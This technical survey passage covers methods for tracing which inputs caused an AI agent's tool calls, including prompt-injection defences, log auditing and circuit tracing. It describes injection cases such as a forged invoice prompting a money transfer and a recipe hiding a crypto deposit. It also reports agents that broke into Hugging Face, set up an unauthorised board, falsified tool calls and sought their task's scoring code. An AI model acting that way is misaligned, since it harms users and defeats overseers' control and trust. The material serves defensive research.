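AttriGuard's shadow run keeps the agent's earlier messages, so it measures only an input's direct effect on the tool call. Suppose the model has read a doctored invoice and written, "I have to make a small transfer first to unlock this document". Weakening the invoice leaves that sentence in place, and the model may still propose the transfer because of it.

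Kim and colleagues describe such a case. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and follow it. The notice announces a rent increase, but an attacker has added a claim that the file is only a preview and that a transfer will unlock the rest. The system cleans the notice, yet the agent still sends the money because it had already accepted the claim in its earlier reasoning.

CausalArmor therefore replaces all the reasoning that follows the first flagged text with a placeholder before requesting a new call. Without this step, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. But the redaction happens only after a flag, so the reasoning is still in the context while CausalArmor computes its scores. Deleting the invoice may then have little effect, and the system may never flag it. MELON drops the agent's earlier messages from its test, which avoids this problem but also removes legitimate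 plans.

A proxy could run the test twice, once with the later reasoning and once without it. If the model still proposes the transfer only when the reasoning is included, the influence now passes through the reasoning. The proxy can't edit an encrypted reasoning block, but it may be able to omit the block if the provider accepts a request without it. It should also keep the original messages, because a redacted history doesn't show how the agent came to accept the false claim.

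### One rerun is one sample

AttriGuard makes one shadow run for each step. He et al. saw occasional variation even at temperature 0, so a call may be missing from the shadow run by chance rather than because of the rewriting.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each legitimate call has an independent 1% chance of failing the test, a task with 18 such calls has a 17% chance that at least one will be wrongly blocked. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it outright.

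Repeating both versions of the request, as AgentSentry does, helps, but a few runs give only a rough estimate of how likely the call is in each. If a call appears in none of ten shadow runs, its probability in that condition could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Ten runs are enough to detect a hidden instruction that makes the call nearly certain in one version and nearly impossible in the other, but not to measure a slight influence from a newsletter.

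CausalArmor does not sample in its first stage, because it scores a fixed call instead of generating new ones. The new call generated after cleaning, however, is sampled.

### Decisions that the user hands to a document

Sometimes the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document, with a request like "Do everything on this to-do list." The list then determines which tools the agent uses. If someone adds a malicious task to the list, the resulting tool call depends on the list and also follows from the user's request.

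AttriGuard excludes cases in which the user lets untrusted content fully determine the action or a critical argument. It also excludes attacks that only change text. Together, these exclusions removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases from its AgentDojo tests. AttriGuard still covers more limited delegation. For example, a user may ask the agent to email Alice if a page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The user has then let the page's language determine which of the two gets the email, but hasn't authorized the page to change the recipient to anyone else.

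MELON raised nine false alarms on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with GPT-4o, all on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real security risks because nobody had checked the instructions. Even so, the agent failed to do what the user had asked.

To settle this disagreement, the proxy needs a rule about what the user can delegate. More reruns would only confirm that the document directed the agent, which is what the user asked for.

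## Reconstructing influence from logs: NeuroTaint

A payment may turn out to be wrong only weeks after it went out, when the provider may have retired the model and the auditor may have only the log. Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint (April 2026) to audit such logs. Like taint tracking, it starts from all the outside texts that could have reached a tool call. It then uses the wording of the call and, if necessary, a language model's output to decide which of them did.

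The log has to contain every tool call with its arguments and result, every memory read and write, and the model's reasoning. A proxy can supply all of this except encrypted reasoning and anything that runs on the provider's servers. A policy file lists the *sources*, tools whose results may contain an attacker's text (such as a web search), and the *sinks*, tools that can do damage (such as one that sends email). NeuroTaint reports which sources influenced each call to a sink, and by what path. It doesn't determine whether the influence was harmful, so it reports the influence of a genuine invoice that supplies an account number just as it would that of a forged one.

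### A graph that outlasts the session

NeuroTaint records tool calls as nodes in a graph. Each node holds the call's arguments, its session and the labels of any outside text it carries. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels next to it. At the end of the session, NeuroTaint writes the whole graph to disk. If the agent retrieves the saved text later, the labels come back with it.

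In one of the paper's three main examples, an agent with a permanent memory saves a confidential forecast that revenue from "Project Atlas" will reach $84.6 million. Three days later, in a new session, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent looks up its notes and includes the figure. The log of the second session contains only a memory lookup and a report, but the graph connects the report to the document from the first session.

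NeuroTaint checks whether a retrieved labelled note influenced a later sink call, rather than raising an alarm on the retrieval alone. Without this check, every action after a memory lookup would count as influenced, and label creep would continue from one session to the next.

In the payment example, the assistant might save a summary of the policy note D3 on Monday and pay Harlow Paper on Thursday. The graph would keep D3 as a candidate even though Thursday's context contains only the summary. This depends on the memory store preserving the labels. If another program merges two notes, or the agent copies one into a plain text file, the link to D3 can be lost.

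### Four ways to match content

For each sink call, the graph supplies all the source texts that have a path to it. NeuroTaint compares them with the call's arguments in four ways, starting with the cheapest and most precise:

1. *Planted marker.* When a source returns a text, NeuroTaint adds a unique random string to it. If the string reappears in an argument, the agent copied it from that text.
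2. *Common subsequence.* This check finds the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other material in between. It divides the length of the sequence by the length of the shorter text. The usual threshold for a match is 0.15.
3. *Embedding similarity.* A small model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The texts match if the similarity of the two lists reaches 0.60, or 0.85 for text the agent retrieved from memory or a document store.
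4. *Similarity by fragment.* One relevant paragraph has little effect on the embedding of a long web page, so this check splits the source into groups of sentences and compares each group separately.

The third check is meant to catch rewording. In another of the paper's examples, a research agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note "in polished analyst language" and include it in its memo. The memo then describes the patient's cancer and treatment without quoting the page. The marker is gone and few of the original words remain, but the meaning is close enough for a match.

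The marker has to be in the text before the agent reads it, so it can't help with logs recorded without it. It also changes the context that the auditor wants to study, and it can end up in real messages. In one example, it appears at the end of an email the agent drafts.

The second check's threshold is so low that it can match unrelated texts. Suppose the account number in the payment is 40218837, and the newsletter D4 contains the year 2024 and later a price of £37. If the check compares single characters, it finds the digits 0, 2, 3 and 7 in the same order in both texts. That is four of the account number's eight digits, so the newsletter scores 0.50, more than three times the threshold. The invoice D1 and the supplier record D2 both score 1.00. If the policy file lists the inbox as a source but not the company's own records, NeuroTaint would report the invoice even if the model used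 the supplier record.

### Asking what the agent would have done

If none of the four checks finds a match, NeuroTaint prompts a language model, the *judge*, with a counterfactual question. The prompt describes two versions of the agent's history, identical except that the second replaces the source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found". The judge predicts whether the agent would still make the same call in the second version. If it predicts that the agent would not, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow and the judge's stated confidence, which Cai and colleagues say is not a calibrated probability.

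According to the paper, the judge's answer reveals the influence of the poisoned search result that makes an agent post data to an outside server. But the server's address reappears in the agent's call, so the second check should already have matched it. Under the paper's own rules, NeuroTaint would then never have used the judge.

The same rule could make NeuroTaint miss the policy note in the payment example. Once the account number matches the invoice, NeuroTaint records an explicit flow and doesn't check why the assistant chose the approval tool. An auditor could ask the judge about every source, whether or not its content matches. At an average of 457 tokens per question, this would usually be practical.

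NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time, so it can miss overdetermined calls, as other leave-one-out tests do, even if the judge predicts correctly.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled such flows, so they built TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent-building toolkits. In half of them a source is supposed to influence a sink, and in the other half it isn't. GPT-4.1-mini was the agent in the main test. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted it as detected if a system flagged at least three of the runs.

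NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 (the share of its alarms that were right) and a recall of 0.935 (the share of the flows it found). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.928. FIDES, which Cai and colleagues used as a baseline, had a precision of 0.505, a recall of 0.540 and an F1 score of 0.522. The table gives recall by the kind of evidence each scenario is supposed to require.

| Evidence | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
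|---|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | 15 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 0.882 | 0.471 |
| Matching fragments | 15 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Counterfactual question | 40 | 0.925 | 0.425 |

The last row shows that NeuroTaint flagged 37 of the 40 scenarios designed around an implicit flow. A content check may have flagged some of them first, so the row doesn't measure how good the judge is. The paper mentions tests with individual checks switched off but doesn't report their results.

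NeuroTaint missed 13 flows. Ten of these depended on similarity of meaning. Of those ten, seven involved text the agent had paraphrased repeatedly, two crossed from one session or agent to another, and one was a deliberately borderline case. The other three misses were implicit flows.

Of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms, 14 came from scenarios in which the output is about the same topic as a source but doesn't derive from it. TaintBench has only 14 such scenarios, so NeuroTaint flagged all of them. The other two false alarms came from the remaining 186 scenarios without a flow. In real work, an agent mostly reads documents about the topic of its task, so this kind of overlap, and the false alarms it causes, would probably be much more common than in TaintBench. If 100 of the 200 scenarios without a flow had this overlap and NeuroTaint flagged the same share of each kind, its precision would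 fall to about 0.65.

The thresholds may also have affected the measured precision. The paper states that "safe-control policies" require an embedding similarity of 0.95 instead of 0.60, but it doesn't explain which scenarios use these policies. If the scenarios without a flow use them, NeuroTaint was least sensitive where any alarm would have been false.

Cai and colleagues also had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, review NeuroTaint's 203 alarms. It rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct ones. However, they had told it to assume that the flow had happened and to decide only whether the action was dangerous. They also gave it each scenario's identifier and type of flow. These labels would have revealed the answer if they resembled the benchmark's own names, such as "topical-overlap control".

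### FIDES as a detector

A detector that raised an alarm in every TaintBench scenario would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, well above the 0.522 for FIDES. But this F1 is a poor measure of FIDES, which is designed to prevent flows by hiding untrusted text and blocking calls. FIDES labels show what could have influenced a call, so flagging a call that followed a web search can be correct even if the search had no effect. TaintBench counts this as a false alarm.

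The baseline's misses are harder to explain. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 toolkits, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. The scenarios come from shared templates, so this suggests that the labels didn't work in those toolkits. If those four toolkits were excluded, its recall would be 0.675 and its F1 0.58. FIDES also missed 23 of the 40 implicit flows, although the join rule covers them if the source is labeled correctly. Cai and colleagues describe their baseline as looking for known paths between tools, which may be narrower than the system Costa and colleagues designed.

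FIDES missed other flows because the two systems have different purposes. It found only five of the 30 flows between sessions or agents, because its labels disappeared when a session ended. It found one of the ten flows from sources that counted as trusted or had no label, but a system for controlling untrusted text doesn't need to stop those flows.

NeuroTaint and FIDES perform almost equally on benchmarks that other researchers built. On the two versions of InjecAgent, a collection of injection attacks, both have F1 scores above 0.99. On 79 cases from ToolEmu, which simulates risky tool use, both score 0.760. These benchmarks label unsafe actions, not influence, so they don't test NeuroTaint's main claim. The only evidence that it traces influence better than FIDES comes from TaintBench. In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues list both NeuroTaint and FIDES among the preprints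 without peer review, and advise readers to give conclusions in this area less weight for that reason.

### Why recall fell with stronger agents

NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, and to 0.521 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cai and colleagues point out that stronger models may refuse to follow an attack before it reaches a sink. TaintBench labels each scenario by what it is designed to produce, so if Opus ignores the hidden instruction, NeuroTaint is still marked as missing a flow that never took place.

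Recall in this test is therefore roughly a product:

recall ≈ share of intended flows that happened × share of those that NeuroTaint detected

Recall would be about 0.55 if 60% of the flows happened and NeuroTaint detected 91% of them, or if every flow happened and NeuroTaint missed 45% of them. In the first case, Opus resists many attacks and NeuroTaint works almost as well as before. In the second, NeuroTaint often fails to detect when Opus uses a source, perhaps because a stronger model rewords its sources more thoroughly. To distinguish these cases, which the published figures don't do, the researchers would have to label each run with the flows that happened in it.

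The same problem affects the main result to a lesser degree. Two authors reviewed all 400 templates and some of the recorded runs before comparing the systems, and settled disagreements by asking whether the source should be necessary for the call. This is a reasonable way to check that a scenario makes sense, but it doesn't measure influence. The paper defines an implicit flow as one where replacing the source with neutral text would change the call. The researchers could have also run every scenario with neutral text, but the paper reports no such runs. NeuroTaint's recall of 0.935 therefore shows how well it agrees with the design of the scenarios.

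### Predicted and executed counterfactuals

In one passage, Cai and colleagues write that NeuroTaint "re-queries the agent" after replacing a suspicious email with neutral text. But the prompt they publish instructs the judge to predict whether the agent would still act. AttriGuard and CausalArmor, by contrast, send the altered context to the acting model and observe what it does.

An assistant that follows the policy note and one that uses the approval tool for every payment can leave the same log. No judge that reads only the log can tell them apart, so any single answer about whether the note influenced the decision is wrong for one of them.

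Judges may also rely too much on how a text reads. A policy note such as "use the approval tool for payments above £5,000" looks like an obvious reason for the choice, so a judge will probably predict that removing it would matter. The judge could easily overlook a less obvious influence, such as an example of an earlier payment that the model imitated.

Research on failed agent runs has the same problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe AgentLocate, a system that looks for the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. A judge estimates the effect of the correction from the log, without the correction being made. In MAST, another project they discuss, researchers labelled the causes of failure in 150 recorded runs but found that one supposed cause, poor verification, was also common in successful runs. Labels from a finished log can't show whether something caused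 a failure or only accompanied it.

The judge's accuracy also depends on the prompt. *DoVer* (2025) tested GPT-4o on logs in which annotators had marked the step responsible for a failure. Given a whole log at once, the model picked the marked step in 6% of cases. Numbering the steps and adding a short reminder of the annotators' guidelines raised this to 24%. Current models may do much better. However, the annotators weren't always certain which step was responsible, so even a perfect score would only show agreement with their judgement.

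Some systems have the model infer the graph as well. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes one that rebuilds the causal structure of a run from its log, and warns that invented connections may carry over into the diagnosis. NeuroTaint is safer in this respect because it builds its graph from recorded events and stored labels and uses the judge only at the end.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept predictions if researchers have validated them with executed interventions on a representative set of cases and reported how far they can be trusted. For NeuroTaint, that would mean taking a sample of sink calls, sending the acting model each context several times with and without the source, and comparing the results with the judge's predictions. If, say, 95% of the judge's confident predictions were right, an auditor could use the judge on similar logs when a rerun is impossible.

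Until someone does this, a NeuroTaint report is best used to decide what to test. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends treating any attribution from logs as a hypothesis. It adds that one successful replay isn't enough to confirm it. An auditor who still has access to the model could start with the source that NeuroTaint identifies and rerun only the decision in question. Shah resamples a step and also follows the run to its outcome, but so far he has checked the method only on synthetic examples.

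### Motives in the Hugging Face records

Sometimes nobody can rerun the model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research examined the records and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved and closed it to researchers, so the investigators couldn't test what it would have done with different inputs.

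The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators could usually trace a message to the agent that wrote it. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified some tool calls. The records had gaps, but METR found that they covered the vast majority of the relevant messages and activity.

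The agents' motives required inference. The investigators had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. on 11 July, when the most agents were joining, and tag every motive they found. An agent could have several:

- 97 showed interest in the program that would score their tasks, such as its source code.
- 89 were looking for solutions, or for records of earlier attempts.
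- 25 were following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour.
- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

When the AI systems had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scoring program for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the tags carefully.

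These numbers may not reflect the agents' actual motives, for two reasons. First, the tags depend on how GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the investigators used, interpreted a long and often cryptic text. It made several errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. Second, even a correct tag records only a reason that an agent wrote down, and written reasoning can leave out what influenced a decision.

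The records are also limited evidence of how the agents influenced each other. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another posted a working copy of the method to the board. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. At least one wrote in its reasoning that it should switch to the Hugging Face project because of the discovery. The timing and that statement make it likely that the post drew agents in. It is unknown how many would have joined without the post, because finding out would have required restarting agents from before it appeared and keeping it from them.

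## Tracing influence inside the model: circuit tracing of tool calls

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can read the numbers that the model computes on the way to an output, and change them partway through a run. If the company has stored the context and kept the same version of the model, it can recompute those numbers weeks later. They may also show whether the model took Harlow Paper's account number from the invoice D1 or from the supplier record D2 when it had both, which removing documents can't show.

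A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token in its context and updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) processes each token's list separately. The *weights* are the numbers set during training, and the *activations* are the numbers the model computes for a particular context. The activations at the last token determine the probabilities for the next token.

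The methods below mostly explain one output token at a time, so an auditor has to choose which token to examine. If the approval tool is called "hold_payment" and the ordinary one "send_payment", the word "hold" or "send" determines which tool the model calls.

### Attention weights and gradients

An attention head assigns an *attention weight* to each token it can read, and these weights add up to 1. A larger weight means the head takes more of its information from that token. If several heads have large weights on the policy note D3 just before the model writes "hold", the note is worth investigating. A *gradient* measures how fast the output would change if one internal number changed slightly. Both take little compute because they need only one run of the model, plus one backward pass for the gradients.

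Zhong and colleagues combine the two in RTBAS, the system that redacts irrelevant passages before the main model acts. For an input token i and an output token o, the score is

score(i, o) = sum over all heads of |attention weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight|

where the loss is high if the model considers o unlikely. Each product estimates how much the loss would change if that weight fell to zero. Because the formula ignores signs, opposite effects can't cancel. If the note makes "hold" more likely through one head and equally less likely through another, it gets a high score, although removing it might change little.

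High attention can mislead in other ways. Many heads put a large weight on the first token of any text, so *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) leaves that token out and rescales the remaining weights. The paper treats attention patterns as a way to form hypotheses. A head can also collect information that later layers ignore. After a few layers, a token's activations contain information from earlier tokens, so a head that attends to the last full stop of newsletter D4 may be picking up something about the policy note before it.

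Gradients have a different weakness. When both copies of the account number are in the context, the model already gives the number a probability close to 1. Slightly weakening either copy barely changes that probability, so both gradients can be close to zero, like the leave-one-out scores.

### RTBAS: using attention to choose labels

Zhong and colleagues compute the sum, the mean and four quantiles of each passage's scores. A small recurrent network takes these statistics for each passage in order and predicts whether the next action depends on that passage and should therefore carry that passage's label. They trained the network on 40 labelled test cases, and it reached 81% accuracy on data it hadn't seen.

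Computing the scores requires an output to explain, so GPT-4o first writes a preliminary message. Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, then reads the context and this message and supplies the attention scores. After the redaction, GPT-4o writes the real message. The scores therefore describe how Phi-3-Mini processes GPT-4o's text.

To justify this, Zhong and colleagues scored 3,424 pairs of tool calls and possible sources with an even smaller model, OPT-125m. On a scale from 0 to 1, 74 to 86% of the sources that a call didn't depend on scored below 0.2. So did 14% of the true sources for calls written by GPT-4o and 44% for calls written by Claude, so a cutoff at 0.2 would miss them. The researchers labelled the true sources by matching text and judging meaning, without removing any source to see whether the call changed, so the test measures how well the scores agree with apparent dependence.

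On the 37 private-data tasks, the attention screener caused unnecessary confirmation requests in 16.2% of cases, compared with 8.1% for the version with a language model as judge and 29.7% for a system that always asks. RTBAS stopped every policy-breaking attack on AgentDojo, but this is weak evidence that attention measures influence, because the redaction and the policy check work even when the screener selects the wrong passages.

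### Activation patching

*Activation patching* is an intervention in which a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the output changes to match the first run's, the copied activation carries information that can determine the output.

In the payment example, an auditor could write a second version of the policy note that raises the limit from £5,000 to £9,000. With the original note the assistant writes "hold", and with the new one it writes "send", because £7,200 is now below the limit. The auditor then repeats the second run, but at one layer replaces the activations of the digit "9" with those of the "5" from the first run. If the assistant now writes "hold", the model was still using information about the limit from that position at that layer. Trying other layers and positions shows where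 the information goes next.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, traced such a route in Qwen3-8B. They paired coding requests that differ in one verb. The model opens a tool call when the verb is "write" and answers in plain text when it is "discuss". Patching had an effect at the verb in the early layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24, copying the activations of that last token made the model open a tool call on every held-out "discuss" prompt.

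A patch at the last token shows that the model's state there controls the output, but not which document produced that state, because by then the model has combined information from the whole context. To test a document's influence, the auditor has to patch that document's tokens.

### Attribution graphs

Patching tests one location at a time, while an *attribution graph* maps many steps together, from the input tokens through internal features to an output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

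A single number inside an MLP usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore train a second network, a *transcoder*, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs from a large set of *features*. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as a harmful request. To build the graph for one prompt, the researchers take four steps:

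1. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add *error nodes* that supply whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
2. Fix the attention weights at their values from the original run, so that the input to each feature becomes a simple sum.
3. Draw an edge from each active source to each feature or output token that it affects. The value of the edge is the activity of the source multiplied by the strength of the connection.
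4. Remove the least important nodes and edges. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%.

They then change some of the features in the original model to check whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

In the payment example, one path might run from "above £5,000" in the policy note to a feature for spending limits, then to a feature for "needs approval", and then to the word "hold". The £7,200 in the user's request would also feed into "needs approval". Suppose this feature receives 3.0 from the note, 2.0 from the amount and 1.0 from an error node, and is active only if the total exceeds 4.5. The total is 6.0, so the feature is active and makes "hold" more likely.

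### What the graphs leave out

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt under study because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoder misses. The match is therefore no evidence that the graph is right. Without error nodes, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model led to the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts in a set that excluded the easiest ones.

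Error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there. In one example, a user disguised a request for malicious software by misspelling words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the misspelled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin.

Fixing the attention weights also hides why attention heads read from one place rather than another. When Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows information reaching the output from the correct option, but not how the model recognised that option as correct. For the account number, a graph might show digits moving from the supplier record to the payment call, but not why the attention heads read that copy rather than the one in the invoice. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues,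 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns through the features that interact to produce them.

The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature can matter because something switched it off. Even an accurate transcoder may compute its results differently from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features, the graphs predicted effects a few layers later fairly well, but predicted effects many layers later much less accurately.

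Finally, the method works only on models for which someone has trained a transcoder. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* starts from an existing one. Training one with the *CLT-Forge* library (2026) took 17 hours on eight H100 processors for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model.

### Zenity Labs: a tool call under prompt injection

In November 2025, Max Fomin used these graphs to study how hidden instructions lead to tool calls. Zenity Labs' *Tools of the Trade* describes the results for Qwen3-1.7B on prompts adapted from the InjecAgent attack collection. Qwen3 starts each tool call with a special marker, so the graphs trace the probability of that marker.

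In the first case, the agent searches a user's Evernote notes, and the search result contains the attacker's instructions. The model then calls an Amazon tool but doesn't send the email the attacker also wanted. In the second case, a browser tool returns a blueberry scone recipe with an instruction to deposit $2,000 at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the model immediately calls the deposit tool. The table shows what happened when Fomin multiplied the activity of certain features by a factor. A factor of −1 reverses a feature's effect.

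| Case | Features | Clear meaning? | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | The strongest one for the marker, at the last token | No | Not given | The model asks the user whether to follow the instructions |
| Notes | Two at the word "email" | Email; "egg" | × 4 | Probability of a tool call falls from 76.2% to 38.1% |
| Notes | The same two | As above | × −3 | It falls from 76.2% to 45.7% |
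| Recipe | Six for the marker, at the last token | No | × −1 | Partly unintelligible reply |
| Recipe | The strongest of these six | No | Not given | No tool call |
| Recipe | Three in the system prompt's explanation of tools | Two mark message boundaries; one unclear | × −1 | No tool call |

The features with the strongest link to the marker could stop the call, but Fomin couldn't tell what most of them represent. An auditor would learn that a number inside the model mattered, but not whether it represented the attacker's request, the format of the conversation or something else.

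The "email" features show why one intervention isn't enough. Both strengthening and reversing them made the tool call less likely, although strengthening them should have made it more likely if they promoted the call. Larger changes made the reply unintelligible. The changes probably disrupted the model in general.

Fomin also found seven features at the marker of an earlier, legitimate tool call. He suggests the model was partly repeating this pattern. But all 544 prompts had the same structure and the attack failed in many of them, so repetition can't be the full explanation.

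Editing the text gave the clearest result. When Fomin added a "title" field to the browser's result, the model stopped making the deposit. In the new graph, a feature that promotes the word "I", a common start to a refusal, was strongly active. Reversing this feature brought the deposit back. However, most of the feature's input came from error nodes, and the features at the title had little influence in the graph. So although the edit showed that the title mattered, the graph showed only the last step before the output, not how the title led to it.

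Such gaps are common in this work. In an earlier Zenity Labs post, *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs*, some graphs had clear features near the input and near the output but no traceable link between them. One graph of a short injected prompt had a *replacement score* of 0.45, which means that 45% of the paths to the output, weighted by strength, ran from the prompt through features, and the rest started at error nodes. *CLT-Forge* reports scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, though with a different kind of transcoder and different prompts.

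### Longer agent runs

The prompt in the first case had 486 tokens, whereas recorded coding sessions often exceed 100,000. Gong and colleagues came closer to realistic conditions by testing simulated customer-service conversations of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, with 16 to 43 tools. They had first computed the average difference in activations between their "write" and "discuss" prompts, a single direction inside the model that they call the tool-call vector. In the conversations, subtracting this vector at the last token stopped 36.7% of the tool calls the model would have made, and adding it produced a call in 70% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

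These tests show that the same internal state helps control tool calls in long contexts, but they don't trace it back to particular messages. Gong and colleagues traced individual features only in the short coding prompts, and they studied only whether the model calls a tool, not which tool it picks or what arguments it supplies.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, studied prompt injection directly. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell whether the model had received a command as an instruction or as data. The probe worked well even when quotation marks did not distinguish the two. In a separate test, they patched the activations along the direction that separates instructions from data. Patching never changed Qwen-2.5-7B's choice between a weather tool and a calculator at the layers they tested up to 16, but it changed 82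 to 98% of choices at layers 18 to 22.

A probe can therefore read a signal at a layer where changing that signal doesn't affect the action. That is enough for an alarm, such as the classifier that Zenity Labs built in February 2026 to score prompts for maliciousness, but it isn't evidence of influence. The patches are also hard to interpret, because both prompts in each pair were direct requests from the user. A pure signal for "instruction or data" should have been the same in both, but exchanging the direction switched the tool, so the direction must carry other information too.

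Yu and colleagues then estimated a new direction from the difference between hijacked and resisted runs on AgentDojo, and tested it on 96 other attack runs. Without intervention, 84.4% of these attacks succeeded. Weakening the signal at the injected text reduced this to 28.1%, while weakening it at a random token left the rate at 83.3%. This test comes closer to attributing an action to a source because it changes the signal specifically at the attacker's words.

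The result depends on where the edit is made. When the researchers edited only the last token before the action, at layer 24, attacks succeeded in 25% of one-step runs but in 84.1% of runs with three or more steps. Editing all the tokens of the tool's output at that layer lowered the overall rate from 54.2% to 32.3%, so a test at one location could have missed much of the influence. Attention to the text around the tool's output also rose between layers 20 and 24, but Yu and colleagues don't claim that this caused the difference. They add that patching measures sensitivity to an edit and doesn't show how the model reached its original decision.

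### Why a correct path doesn't give each token a share

Suppose an auditor has a perfect graph of the payment decision. The "needs approval" feature switches on only if its total input exceeds 4.5. It received 3.0 from the policy note, 2.0 from the amount and 1.0 from elsewhere, so by share of input, the note gets half of the credit and the amount a third. But without the note the total would be 3.0, and without the amount 4.0. Removing either would switch the feature off, so by that measure each is responsible for the whole effect. The edges correctly describe how the total came about in this run, but not what would have happened without one of the inputs.

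The duplicated account number is the opposite case. The graph might show that nearly all the information about the digits came from the supplier record. The model would then have read the number there, but the payment would not have depended on that record, because the attention heads could have read the invoice instead.

Gong and colleagues measured a similar dependence between parts of a real prompt. They removed the list of tools or the instructions for formatting a tool call, and compared neutral requests with requests for analysis. The table shows the average probability that the model starts a tool call.

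| Parts of the prompt, besides the request | Neutral request | Request for analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool list and format instructions | 0.849 | 0.004 | 0.845 |
| Role and format instructions | 0.952 | 0.411 | 0.541 |
| Format instructions only | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Role instructions and tool list | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Asking for analysis almost eliminates tool calls in the full prompt but makes almost no difference when only the format instructions remain. The effect of the request's wording therefore depends on the rest of the prompt and can't simply be added to the effects of the other parts. A rule such as the Shapley value would assign each part a single number, but another rule could assign different numbers that are also consistent with the measurements.

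In this model, the prompt's standing instructions make a tool call likely by default, but requests for analysis activate features that suppress it. When the researchers switched off the five strongest suppressing features, the model opened a tool call on 25.5% of these requests. A tool call can therefore happen partly because nothing in the context suppressed it, and that absence can't be attributed to any token in the context.

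### Closed models

A proxy in front of a closed model can't use attention weights, gradients, activation patching or attribution graphs on that model. All four require its activations, gradients also require a backward pass through its weights, and patching requires control over the computation while it runs. Token probabilities, where a provider offers them, can't replace these methods. The provider could use the four methods itself and share the results, but the auditor would have to trust the results.

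The proxy can apply all four methods to an open stand-in model, as RTBAS does with attention, but the results then describe the stand-in, and internal details vary considerably between models. Gong and colleagues found the tool-call vector at layers ranging from 24 to 35 in seven open models. On new kinds of tasks, the vector controlled every decision they tested in Qwen3-8B but only 43% in Granite-3.3-8B.

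A proxy can make the text edits used in these studies without such access. It can add a title to a tool result, replace one verb in a request, or change the limit in the policy note from £5,000 to £9,000, then count how often the closed model still makes the same call.
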